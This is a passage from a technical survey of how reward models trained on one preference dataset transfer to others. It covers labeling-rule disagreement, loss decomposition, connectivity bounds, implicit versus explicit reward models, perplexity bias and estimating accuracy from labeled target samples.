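Training pairs can be weighted by their estimated effect on a benchmark instead of by density ratios. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does this for the public Skywork preference dataset, using a benchmark called RM-Bench, to stop a reward model from relying on surface cues that happen to predict the preferred response in the training data. The method samples many slightly different versions of a trained reward model to estimate how increasing each pair's weight would change the loss on each part of the benchmark. It then calculates the weights that should produce the desired changes and retrains the model with them. This avoids estimating densities, but measuring the loss on the benchmark requires labeled target pairs.

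## How much of the loss comes from different labeling rules?

Reweighting can correct for differences in the comparisons that two datasets contain, but not for judges who would choose differently between the same two responses. A transfer matrix doesn't separate these two causes of loss, because public preference datasets rarely share any pairs. Some experiments separate them by changing the text while keeping the labels or judges fixed, and a few results allow a comparison of different labels or judges on the same text.

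### New text with the same judges or labels

Lin and colleagues kept the judges the same while changing either the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or the responses (to new ones from Llama 3). They published the accuracies only in a bar chart, without numbers. They concluded that the implicit reward models from direct preference training do worse than ordinary ones under both kinds of shift.

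Their larger experiment, which mixes both kinds of shift, gives numbers for this comparison. With HH-RLHF as the source and Gemma-2B as the base model, the ordinary and implicit reward models both scored 70.8% on the source test set. On the other five datasets, the ordinary model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. Both were trained on the same labels and tested against the same target judges, so the judges alone can't explain the implicit model's extra 4.4-point drop. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* also describes this weakness, and points out that the two kinds of model can share their data, loss function and language model and differ only in how they compute the reward.

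LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, had already measured the effects of changing prompts and responses separately. They tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on a test set of English summaries, machine-translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German and keeping the original labels. The results below, in percent, are averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy.

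| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. In a second test, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Under light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Under heavy damage, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the intact text. Completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the team expected, which suggests that the model's scores depended little on the request. Such a model will make mistakes wherever the better response depends on the request, even if the judges never change their standards.

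LeVine and colleagues warn that the original preference label may no longer be right when the text is heavily damaged. Translation poses a milder form of this risk, because a poor translation can make the better summary worse.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, trained models on both sides of the shift, so their results give a target-relative gap. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets, translated them into four languages, and trained one reward model per language. They then tested the models on translated versions of RewardBench. These are the mean accuracies in percent:

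| Test language | Llama 3B, trained on that language | Llama 3B, trained on English | Qwen 3B, trained on that language | Qwen 3B, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English training was better on average in all eight cases, by 2.6 to 6.0 points, so every gap is negative. The differences varied widely by subject. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model was 26.7 points better on reasoning but 14.0 points worse on ordinary chat. Machine translation may also have damaged the non-English training data.

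Hong and colleagues also tested reward models trained by other teams. The accuracy of one, ArmoRM-8B, fell from 90.4% in English to 69.6% in Chinese. This drop is about as large as the largest ones in the matrix by Le and colleagues, even though no new judges had labeled the data. A large drop alone is therefore not evidence that two groups of judges disagree.

The earlier translation experiment with DIAL, which used Reddit comments and Gemma-2B, found the opposite, with training on the target language ahead by about four points. The effect of a change in language evidently depends on the base model and the material. Some changes of wording hardly matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences on its test pairs persist when the responses are paraphrased.

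### Why length doesn't settle the question

Two groups of judges can look very different in simple statistics even if they follow the same labeling rule. In the data that Le and colleagues used, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of HH-RLHF's helpful pairs but only 34% of RAIL's. If the two datasets contained the same pairs, at least 25% of the labels would have to conflict. Because they contain different pairs, one rule can produce both figures. Suppose that the judges for both datasets prefer the longer response 60% of the time for harmless requests and 30% of the time for dangerous ones. They would then prefer the longer response in 59% of pairs if 3% of the requests were dangerous, and in 34% if 87% were.

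Similar percentages don't prove agreement either. The longer response wins in 56% of pairs in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, but two sets of labels for the same pairs could each have that percentage and disagree on up to 88% of them. The 59% and 34% also come from different categories, and within each category the percentages differ by at most nine points.

A reward model can also make errors on the target by relying on a pattern that was harmless in the source. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models overgeneralize simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. They memorize the training pairs that violate a cue, but reward the cue on unfamiliar pairs. They also memorize incidental details of how a dataset was built, such as which language model wrote a response in the PRISM dataset. A model that has learned to favor long answers will fail on a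 target where short ones are better, even if the same people judged both datasets.

### Different judges

The clearest case of different labeling rules is still helpfulness versus harmlessness, where PKU-SafeRLHF has two labels for the same pairs. Differences within a category are harder to establish. Whether the judges were human or AI doesn't explain which transfers go badly. Humans labeled HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, yet for both base models the accuracy gap from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback is less than half the gap from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF's helpful pairs. People and GPT-4 may still disagree often, and this comparison can't rule that out because the two human-labeled datasets differ in many ways besides their judges.

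Le and colleagues' results also contain a relabeling experiment of sorts. One of the training methods they compared, SEAM, replaces the original labels of the source pairs. The large model, before any reward training, writes rationales based on general principles, and a small model then chooses the label. The table compares models trained on HelpSteer3 pairs with the original labels and with SEAM's, in percent:

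| Model and labels | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Llama, SEAM labels | 58.4 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen, original labels | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen, SEAM labels | 64.2 | 67.6 | 73.2 |

With the new labels, Qwen lost 15 points on HelpSteer3 but gained 9.2 points on HH-RLHF, closing about 70% of the gap there. Evidently, the HelpSteer3 comparisons were good enough to learn from, but something in the original labels made the model's choices match those of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers less often. For Llama, the new labels closed only about a sixth of the gap.

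This result could have causes other than disagreement between the two groups of people. The original labels may have taught Qwen a shortcut that works for HelpSteer3's long answers but fails on HH-RLHF's short ones. Noisier labels may also have left more of Qwen's earlier knowledge intact. SEAM's labels gave higher accuracy than the originals in only seven of the 24 transfers, so they aren't better in general.

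### Noise and disagreement

Two people can follow the same labeling rule and still choose differently. Anthropic's researchers and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time, but this could happen even if everyone followed the same rule. If each person independently picked the favored response 75.5% of the time, two people would agree with probability 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63.

Telling the two apart requires repeated labels from both groups. For a given pair, let $p$ be the probability that a judge from the source group prefers the first response, and $q$ the probability for a judge from the target group. Two judges from the source group agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and one judge from each group with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. Write $A_S$ and $A_T$ for the average agreement within each group and $A_{ST}$ for the average agreement between them. A little algebra gives

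$$\frac{A_S+A_T}{2} - A_{ST} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-q)^2\big]$$

If agreement is 70% within both groups and 65% between them, the mean squared difference between the two groups' probabilities is 0.05, so they typically differ by about 22 percentage points. If agreement between the groups is also 70%, the labeling rules are the same and all the conflicts are noise. Two labels per group for each pair are enough to estimate this difference. HelpSteer3 already has three to five, but its makers removed the most contested pairs, so agreement among its judges would look too high.

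Noise and disagreement also affect the two measures of loss differently. Suppose source judges prefer response $a$ 80% of the time and the reward model has learned to choose it. If target judges prefer $a$ 70% of the time, accuracy on the pair drops by 10 points, but a target-trained model would also choose $a$, so the gap between the two models is zero. If target judges prefer $a$ 30% of the time, accuracy drops by 50 points and the gap is 40 points. With enough data and a flexible enough model, only a reversal of the majority preference contributes to the gap.

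Noise also reduces how much accuracy a model loses on each reversed pair. The Llama model trained on HH-RLHF's helpful pairs gets 72.6% on them. We assume for simplicity that it always picks the favored response and that this response wins 72.6% of the time in every pair. A source-trained model then loses 45 points on each reversed pair, so 26% of the pairs would have to be reversed to produce the 11.7-point gap from HelpSteer3, compared with 12% without noise.

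A reward model is usually trained on one label per pair, so it can't distinguish an accidental choice from a principled one. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, the pairs that reward models memorize include some whose responses differ only subtly, where noise is likely, and some on controversial topics, where people really disagree.

### Dividing a drop into its parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to split a performance drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels, without relabeling any data. They designed it for ordinary classifiers, but it also applies to preference pairs if each comparison (the prompt and both responses, in random order) counts as one input.

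Let $R_S(z)$ be the probability that the reward model is wrong about comparison $z$ when a source judge labels it, and $R_T(z)$ the same for a target judge. The two can only be compared on pairs that could occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $M$, which gives a comparison a high probability only if both datasets do:

$$M(z) \propto \frac{\tilde P_S(z)\,\tilde P_T(z)}{\tilde P_S(z)+\tilde P_T(z)}$$

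The source-relative drop is then the sum of three terms:

$$\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_S = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_S]}_{\text{source to shared pairs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_T-R_S]}_{\text{labeling rule}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_M[R_T]}_{\text{shared to target pairs}}$$

Suppose the source is half stories and half advice, and the target is half advice and half code, so they share only advice. The model is wrong on 10% of stories and 20% of advice by the source's labels, and on 30% of advice and 40% of code by the target's labels. Its error therefore rises from 15% on the source to 35% on the target. Of those 20 points, 5 arise because advice is harder than the average source pair, 10 because the target's judges label advice differently, and 5 because code is harder than advice.

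In practice the calculation takes five steps:

1. Measure the reward model's error on labeled test pairs from both datasets.
2. Train a classifier on the comparisons, without preferences and with equal numbers from each dataset, to estimate the probability $c$ that a comparison came from the target.
3. Weight each source test pair by $c$ and each target test pair by $1-c$, so that pairs typical of only one dataset count for little.
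4. Calculate the weighted error on each side, which estimates $\mathbb{E}_M[R_S]$ and $\mathbb{E}_M[R_T]$.
5. Subtract neighboring values to get the three terms.

The method uses data more efficiently than importance weighting because its weights never exceed 1, whereas density ratios have no upper limit. Suppose again that a classifier mislabels 2% of the pairs from HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF and is equally confident in all its answers. HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs would then count as about 72 in the weighted average, compared with 19 under density ratios, and HH-RLHF's 2,332 would count as about 183. The labeling-rule term would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large for a single transfer with a drop of 18.4 points unless the term is very large. A few thousand more labeled pairs from each dataset would make the estimate usable.

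The labeling-rule term covers only shared pairs. If judges in the example also disagreed about code, the last term would count their disagreement as a change of text. The labeling-rule term also counts a target group that is merely noisier as having a different rule, so telling the two apart requires repeated labels.

An incomplete description of the inputs has the opposite effect and makes a change in the inputs look like a change in the labeling rule. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, but adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Preference datasets seldom record everything the judges knew, such as their instructions,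 so missing information could easily be mistaken for a difference in taste.

Full texts may be so easy to tell apart that hardly any pairs count as shared, but the method of Cai and colleagues also works with a learned embedding in place of the input. They used this version to examine satellite-image classifiers trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. Adversarial training with a domain classifier, an earlier method related to DIAL, reduced the loss from changed embeddings, as intended. But the loss from a changed relationship between embeddings and labels grew, and accuracy on the later images was no better than with ordinary training. For a reward model, a large labeling-rule term computed from embeddings could therefore mean that the embeddings leave out something the judges care about.

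### What the published accuracies leave open

Different labeling rules could account for anything from none to all of Llama's 11.7-point gap from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF. Both groups of judges may follow the same rule, which a model trained on long, detailed answers applies badly to short chats. Or the model may correctly predict what HelpSteer3's judges would choose in those chats, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose differently. Both explanations would produce the same transfer matrix, and Le and colleagues also say that their design can't separate the causes.

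A loss of average size can occur without any disagreement between labeling rules. The gaps average 5.2 points, and in the experiments with DIAL, going from formal English to the original Reddit text lowered accuracy by nearly six points with the labels unchanged. In a few transfers, accuracy is also too high to leave much room for disagreement. The Llama model trained on RAIL matches 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, so the two labeling rules are unlikely to conflict much unless the model happens to depart from RAIL's judges exactly where they differ from PKU-SafeRLHF's.

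Having the source's judges relabel target pairs would narrow the range much further, because it measures $R_S$ on the target directly and doesn't depend on shared pairs:

$$\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_S = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[R_S]-\varepsilon_S}_{\text{comparisons}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_T-\mathbb{E}_T[R_S]}_{\text{labeling rule}}$$

UltraFeedback is the easiest source to start with because its judge is a language model, GPT-4, with a published protocol. Relabeling HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs with that protocol would show how much of the drop in accuracy between the two datasets comes from their different labeling rules. If the new labels differed from the old ones on 30% of pairs, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with a total drop of 6.1 points for Llama. The original version of GPT-4 would have to be available, because a newer model might follow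 a different rule.

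## Which other measurements track transfer?

The distances in the bounds compare two datasets and depend little on the reward model. Other possible predictors of transfer use information about the model or existing accuracy measurements.

### Connectivity and margin

A reward model trained on responses of roughly equal length learns little about how much length should count, and it may then go wrong on a target where lengths vary widely. Pukdee and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called connectivity. Write $\Delta_r$ for the lead $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ that a reward function gives the first response. The connectivity from source $S$ to target $T$ is

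$$\kappa(S\to T) = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_T\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over the reward functions in the class. If $\kappa$ is close to zero, two functions can give nearly the same leads on the source and very different ones on the target, so the source data can't show which of them is right.

Unlike the proxy A-distance, connectivity can differ between the two directions of transfer. Swapping source and target inverts every ratio, and the smallest ratio in one direction is a poor guide to the smallest in the other. Suppose scores are weighted sums of length and correctness, and the two features vary independently. In dataset A, the mean squared difference between two responses is 4 for each feature. In dataset B, it is 4 for correctness but 1 for length. The connectivity is then 1 from A to B but 1/4 from B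 to A, because B's pairs contain little information about length.

Connectivity leads to a guarantee in two steps. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, the definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big] \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big]$$

The model can put two responses in the wrong order only if its error in the lead is at least as large as the true lead. The size of that lead, $|\Delta_{r^*}|$, is the pair's margin. For any threshold $k$, a misordered pair must have either a margin below $k$ or an error of at least $k$, and Markov's inequality limits how common such errors are. So

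$$\text{accuracy on } T \ \ge\ P_T\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\,\kappa}$$

where $C$ is a limit on the mean squared error on the source, which shrinks as the training set grows. If 90% of A's pairs have a margin of at least 1 and $C$ is 0.02, a model trained on B has an accuracy of at least 90% − 8% = 82% on A. Accuracy here means agreement with the true scores, and the source labels must come from the same true reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover judges who disagree.

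In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

They also tried the measure on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, computed embeddings with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a linear reward head. All four models faced the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had relabeled:

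| Trained on | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2 |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0 |

Connectivity ranks four of the six pairs of datasets in the same order as accuracy, and margin ranks three. A random ranking of the four datasets would get at least four pairs right 38% of the time, and even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. One of connectivity's two errors matters little because the accuracies of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF differ by less than a point, with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.3. Connectivity correctly ranks SHP as the best of the three foreign sources, while margin ranks HH-RLHF first, although it is the worst.

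Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good transfer needs both high connectivity and large margins, since UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. However, the margins in the table come from the learned reward models. The theorem uses the true reward's margins on the target, which are the same for all four sources. Doubling a model's scores would also double its learned margin without changing its accuracy.

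The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. By definition, a dataset has a connectivity of 1 with itself, but the table lists UltraFeedback's connectivity with itself as 0.0009. Sampling noise lowers the estimate, but a standard random-matrix calculation for 10,000 pairs and 4,096 features suggests it would only fall to around 0.1. The published numbers may still rank the datasets correctly, but they can't go into the bound as they stand.

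### Accuracy on the source

The easiest predictor to obtain is accuracy on the source's own test set. It differs from target accuracy by 12.1 points on average for the gold-trained Llama models, but it could still help in choosing between sources.

In the matrix by Le and colleagues, each target has two foreign sources. Choosing the source whose model is more accurate on its own test set gives the better source for four of six Llama targets and three of six Qwen targets, while guessing would get half right on average. The rule fails badly when RAIL is the target. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gets 89.3% on its own test set and the one trained on HH-RLHF's harmless pairs gets 72.5%, but on RAIL they get 81.2% and 90.2%. Across all twelve Llama transfers, the correlation between source and target accuracy is 0.03.

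Source accuracy looks much better in the Gemma-2B matrix by Lin and colleagues, where it predicts the better source in ten of twelve comparisons, but dataset size does equally well. UltraFeedback has both the highest source accuracy and the most training pairs, and it wins all eight comparisons that involve it. In the other four, between HH-RLHF and Arena, source accuracy predicts the better source twice.

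Comparing sources in this way confuses good training data with easy test sets. Studies of image classifiers mostly fix the source and vary the model instead. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that source and target accuracy rose together across many classifiers, and that the relation was nearly linear once both were suitably rescaled. They also found that the relation was weak for some shifts, and in 2022 Teney and colleagues described datasets where higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy.

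Lin and colleagues' results allow a small version of this test for reward models. They trained three base models on each source, both as ordinary or "explicit" reward models and as the implicit ones that come from direct preference training. The table gives accuracy on the source and the average over five other datasets, in percent:

| Trained on | Base model | Source, explicit | Source, implicit | Targets, explicit | Targets, implicit |
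|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Gemma-2B | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Arena | Gemma-7B | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Arena | Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma-2B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma-7B | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2B | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma-7B | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
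| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

Among explicit models with the same source, the base model with higher source accuracy also has higher target accuracy in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, the target accuracies differ by only 0.2 points. So source accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing a base model, at least among these three.

Source accuracy does not reliably show which type of reward model will be more accurate on the targets. The explicit model is more accurate on the targets in all nine rows, by 2.8 points on average, even though the implicit model is more accurate on the source in four rows and ties in one.

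### Why implicit reward models transfer differently

An implicit reward model has no scoring head. It scores a response by how much likelier preference training has made it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* attributes the weaker transfer to a reliance on particular words. The analysis asks how one training step on a pair $(y^+,y^-)$ changes the score of some other response. If the embeddings stay fixed, an explicit model's score changes in proportion to

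$$\langle h,\ h^+ - h^-\rangle$$

where $h$ is the other response's embedding, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are those of the preferred and rejected responses. A paraphrase of the preferred response has a similar embedding, so its score usually rises too. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Making one word more probable takes probability away from other words that would fit in the same place, so a paraphrase can lose reward when the original gains it.

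The paper tests this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four preferred responses express agreement and four rejected ones express disagreement. Both types of reward model learned to tell the original responses apart perfectly. When tested on paraphrased responses to new prompts, the explicit models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to 1.9%.

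The paper argues against the rival explanation that an implicit model has a harder job because it must also learn to generate good responses. It uses a puzzle where the goal is to find a closed route through a graph that visits every point once. The implicit model recognized valid routes in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce any.

The explicit models' advantage depends on the kind of shift, however. These are mean accuracies for six language models trained on UltraFeedback:

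| Test pairs | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Explicit models lose 13 points from UltraFeedback to mathematics and code, while implicit models gain 7. Lin and colleagues' RewardBench results are mixed. In the Reasoning category with Gemma-2B, the explicit model leads 83.0% to 71.7% when both are trained on UltraFeedback, but the implicit model leads 73.6% to 62.0% when both are trained on Arena. It is therefore still unclear which type transfers better to a new subject.

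### A preference for probable text

The base language model also affects which responses a reward model favors on unfamiliar tasks. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models on one task and tested them on another, across 69 shifts. Some shifts are between very different tasks, and LLaMA-30B did well on many of them. For example, after training on Python problems, it chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions. Other shifts test for specific failures. In one, the prompt offers $100 for disobeying the instruction, and the reward models often preferred the disobedient response.

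A rule that involves no reward training predicted the reward model's target accuracy fairly well. The rule picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words the base model gives higher probability on average. Its accuracy on a target correlated at 0.7 with the reward model's. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of target pairs, more often than it agreed with the correct answer (66%).

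Clymer and colleagues considered whether the reward models had learned to favor low perplexity during training, since the preferred response usually had lower perplexity in the source data too. If so, the reward models should share more mistakes with a rule that picks the lower-perplexity response when that rule works well on the source data, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that fine-tuning tends to draw on features common in the base model's training text, though they call their evidence for this weak.

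The accuracy a model could reach by training on the target hardly predicted transfer (the correlation was below 0.07). But that accuracy was close to 100% for most of the 69 targets, so it varied too little to predict much. Preference datasets differ much more in difficulty. In the Llama matrix, the target-trained model's accuracy correlates at 0.91 with the accuracy of models trained on other datasets and tested on the same target.

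Counting how often a reward model agrees with the perplexity rule requires no labels, but using that count to forecast transfer also requires knowing how often the rule is right on the new target, which takes target preferences. Results from smaller models may be more useful. Across the 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B's accuracies correlated at 0.95 with those of the 13B model, 0.90 with the 7B model and 0.74 with a 3B model from a related family. A developer could therefore test candidate training sets on a small model first.

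### Holding the model close to its starting point

If fine-tuning on one dataset damages features that would be useful elsewhere, the amount of change during training might predict transfer. Le and colleagues tested representation anchoring, a way to limit that change. During training on weak labels, it penalizes the mean squared difference between the model's last-layer activations on response tokens and those of a frozen copy of the base model. The method needs no text from the target, whereas DIAL uses target text to align the embeddings of the two datasets.

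These are the accuracies for Llama trained on HelpSteer3 with weak labels, in percent:

| Weight of the penalty | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| 0.0001 | 77.6 | 61.1 | 71.8 |
| 0.001 | 76.7 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.01 | 76.6 | 58.2 | 70.2 |

The model trained with the lightest penalty transferred best. It did better than the models with heavier penalties, whose activations stayed closer to the base model's, and better than the model that changed most. Simpler restraints also helped in this setting. Stopping training early raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by 2.3 points over standard training, and penalizing changes in the parameters instead of the activations worked better on UltraFeedback than anchoring.

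Over all 24 transfers, anchoring reduced the average shortfall from 6.37 to 5.45 points and improved target accuracy in 17 cases. (The paper's tables differ by up to 0.9 points on a few of these accuracies.) The gold-trained reference models had no anchoring, so the calculation counts the whole gain as a smaller loss from weak labels. It is unknown whether anchoring would also narrow the 5.22-point gap that remains with the original labels.

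Anchoring failed for Qwen on the transfer from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF's helpful pairs. Accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the small model that had supplied the weak labels. Changing the penalty strength or the choice of anchored layer didn't help. The same method raised Llama's accuracy by 6.7 points on the same transfer.

No distance between HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF can explain that contrast, because the datasets are the same in both cases. For the same reason, dataset distance can't explain why the accuracies of explicit and implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback move in opposite directions on mathematics and code. The divergence $d$ does depend on the class of reward functions, but it is usually estimated with a text classifier unrelated to the reward model. Even its exact value would be the same for two training methods that select different functions from the same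 class. Connectivity calculated from embeddings can differ between Llama and Qwen, but it also doesn't account for how training selects among the available functions.

### Scores for a single dataset

The metrics in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, such as information content (which depends on how similar the embeddings of the two responses are), measure only the source dataset, so each metric ranks the sources in the same order for every target.

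The gold-trained matrix doesn't rule this out. For Llama, the better source for every helpfulness target is whichever comes first in the order UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF. The same holds for every harmlessness target with the order RAIL, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF. Qwen's results also fit a fixed order in each category. But with only three datasets per category, random results would fit some fixed order three times out of four. RewardBench provides a clearer counterexample, since the Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback was better at reasoning and the one trained on HH-RLHF was better on safety.

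The simplest score of this kind is the number of training pairs. It picks the better source for two of six Llama targets and three of six Qwen targets, which is no better than guessing.

### Labeling a sample of the target

All these predictors are substitutes for measuring accuracy on the target, which takes surprisingly few labels. Draw $n$ independent pairs from the target, have its judges label them, and let $\hat a$ be the reward model's accuracy on the sample and $a$ its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality states that

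$$P\big(|\hat a - a| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right side to 5% with $n = 1{,}000$ gives $t = 0.043$, so a sample of 1,000 pairs estimates accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is 13.6 points with 100 pairs and 1.4 with 10,000. These margins are slightly conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 3.1 points for 1,000 pairs.

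The inequality holds for any source, model class or labeling rule. The measured accuracy already includes the effects of conflicts between judges and any effect of the base model or training method. By contrast, most of the domain-adaptation bounds for the Llama transfers were above 50% error even with the divergence set to zero.

If judging a pair takes two minutes, 1,000 pairs take about 33 hours, or 100 hours with three judges per pair. The unlabeled pairs that the bounds require take much less work to collect, but a useful guarantee can require hundreds of millions of them, and estimating the joint error still requires target preferences.

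One labeled sample can also be used to evaluate many reward models, provided none of them was trained on it. Dividing the 5% failure probability by twelve makes the guarantee hold for twelve fixed models at once and widens the margin of error from 4.3 to 5.6 points.

Choosing between two models takes even fewer labels, because pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracies. If they disagree on 25% of target pairs, labeling 1,000 random pairs gives the difference with a standard error of about 1.6 points, but only about 250 of those labels matter. Running both models on 4,000 unlabeled pairs instead, and labeling only the roughly 1,000 on which they disagree, halves the standard error to 0.8 points.

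The labeled sample has to resemble the pairs the model will score. Several turns from one conversation aren't independent, and responses keep changing during RLHF, so an old sample becomes less informative. The sample also measures only the total loss, not its causes, unless the source's judges label the same pairs.

People can't label some targets reliably, because even experts struggle to tell which response is better. Clymer and colleagues built their 69 shifts with such cases in mind. They propose testing a training method on similar shifts where people know the answers, such as the shift from easy problems to hard ones. LLaMA-30B, trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles, got about 75% of much harder ones right.
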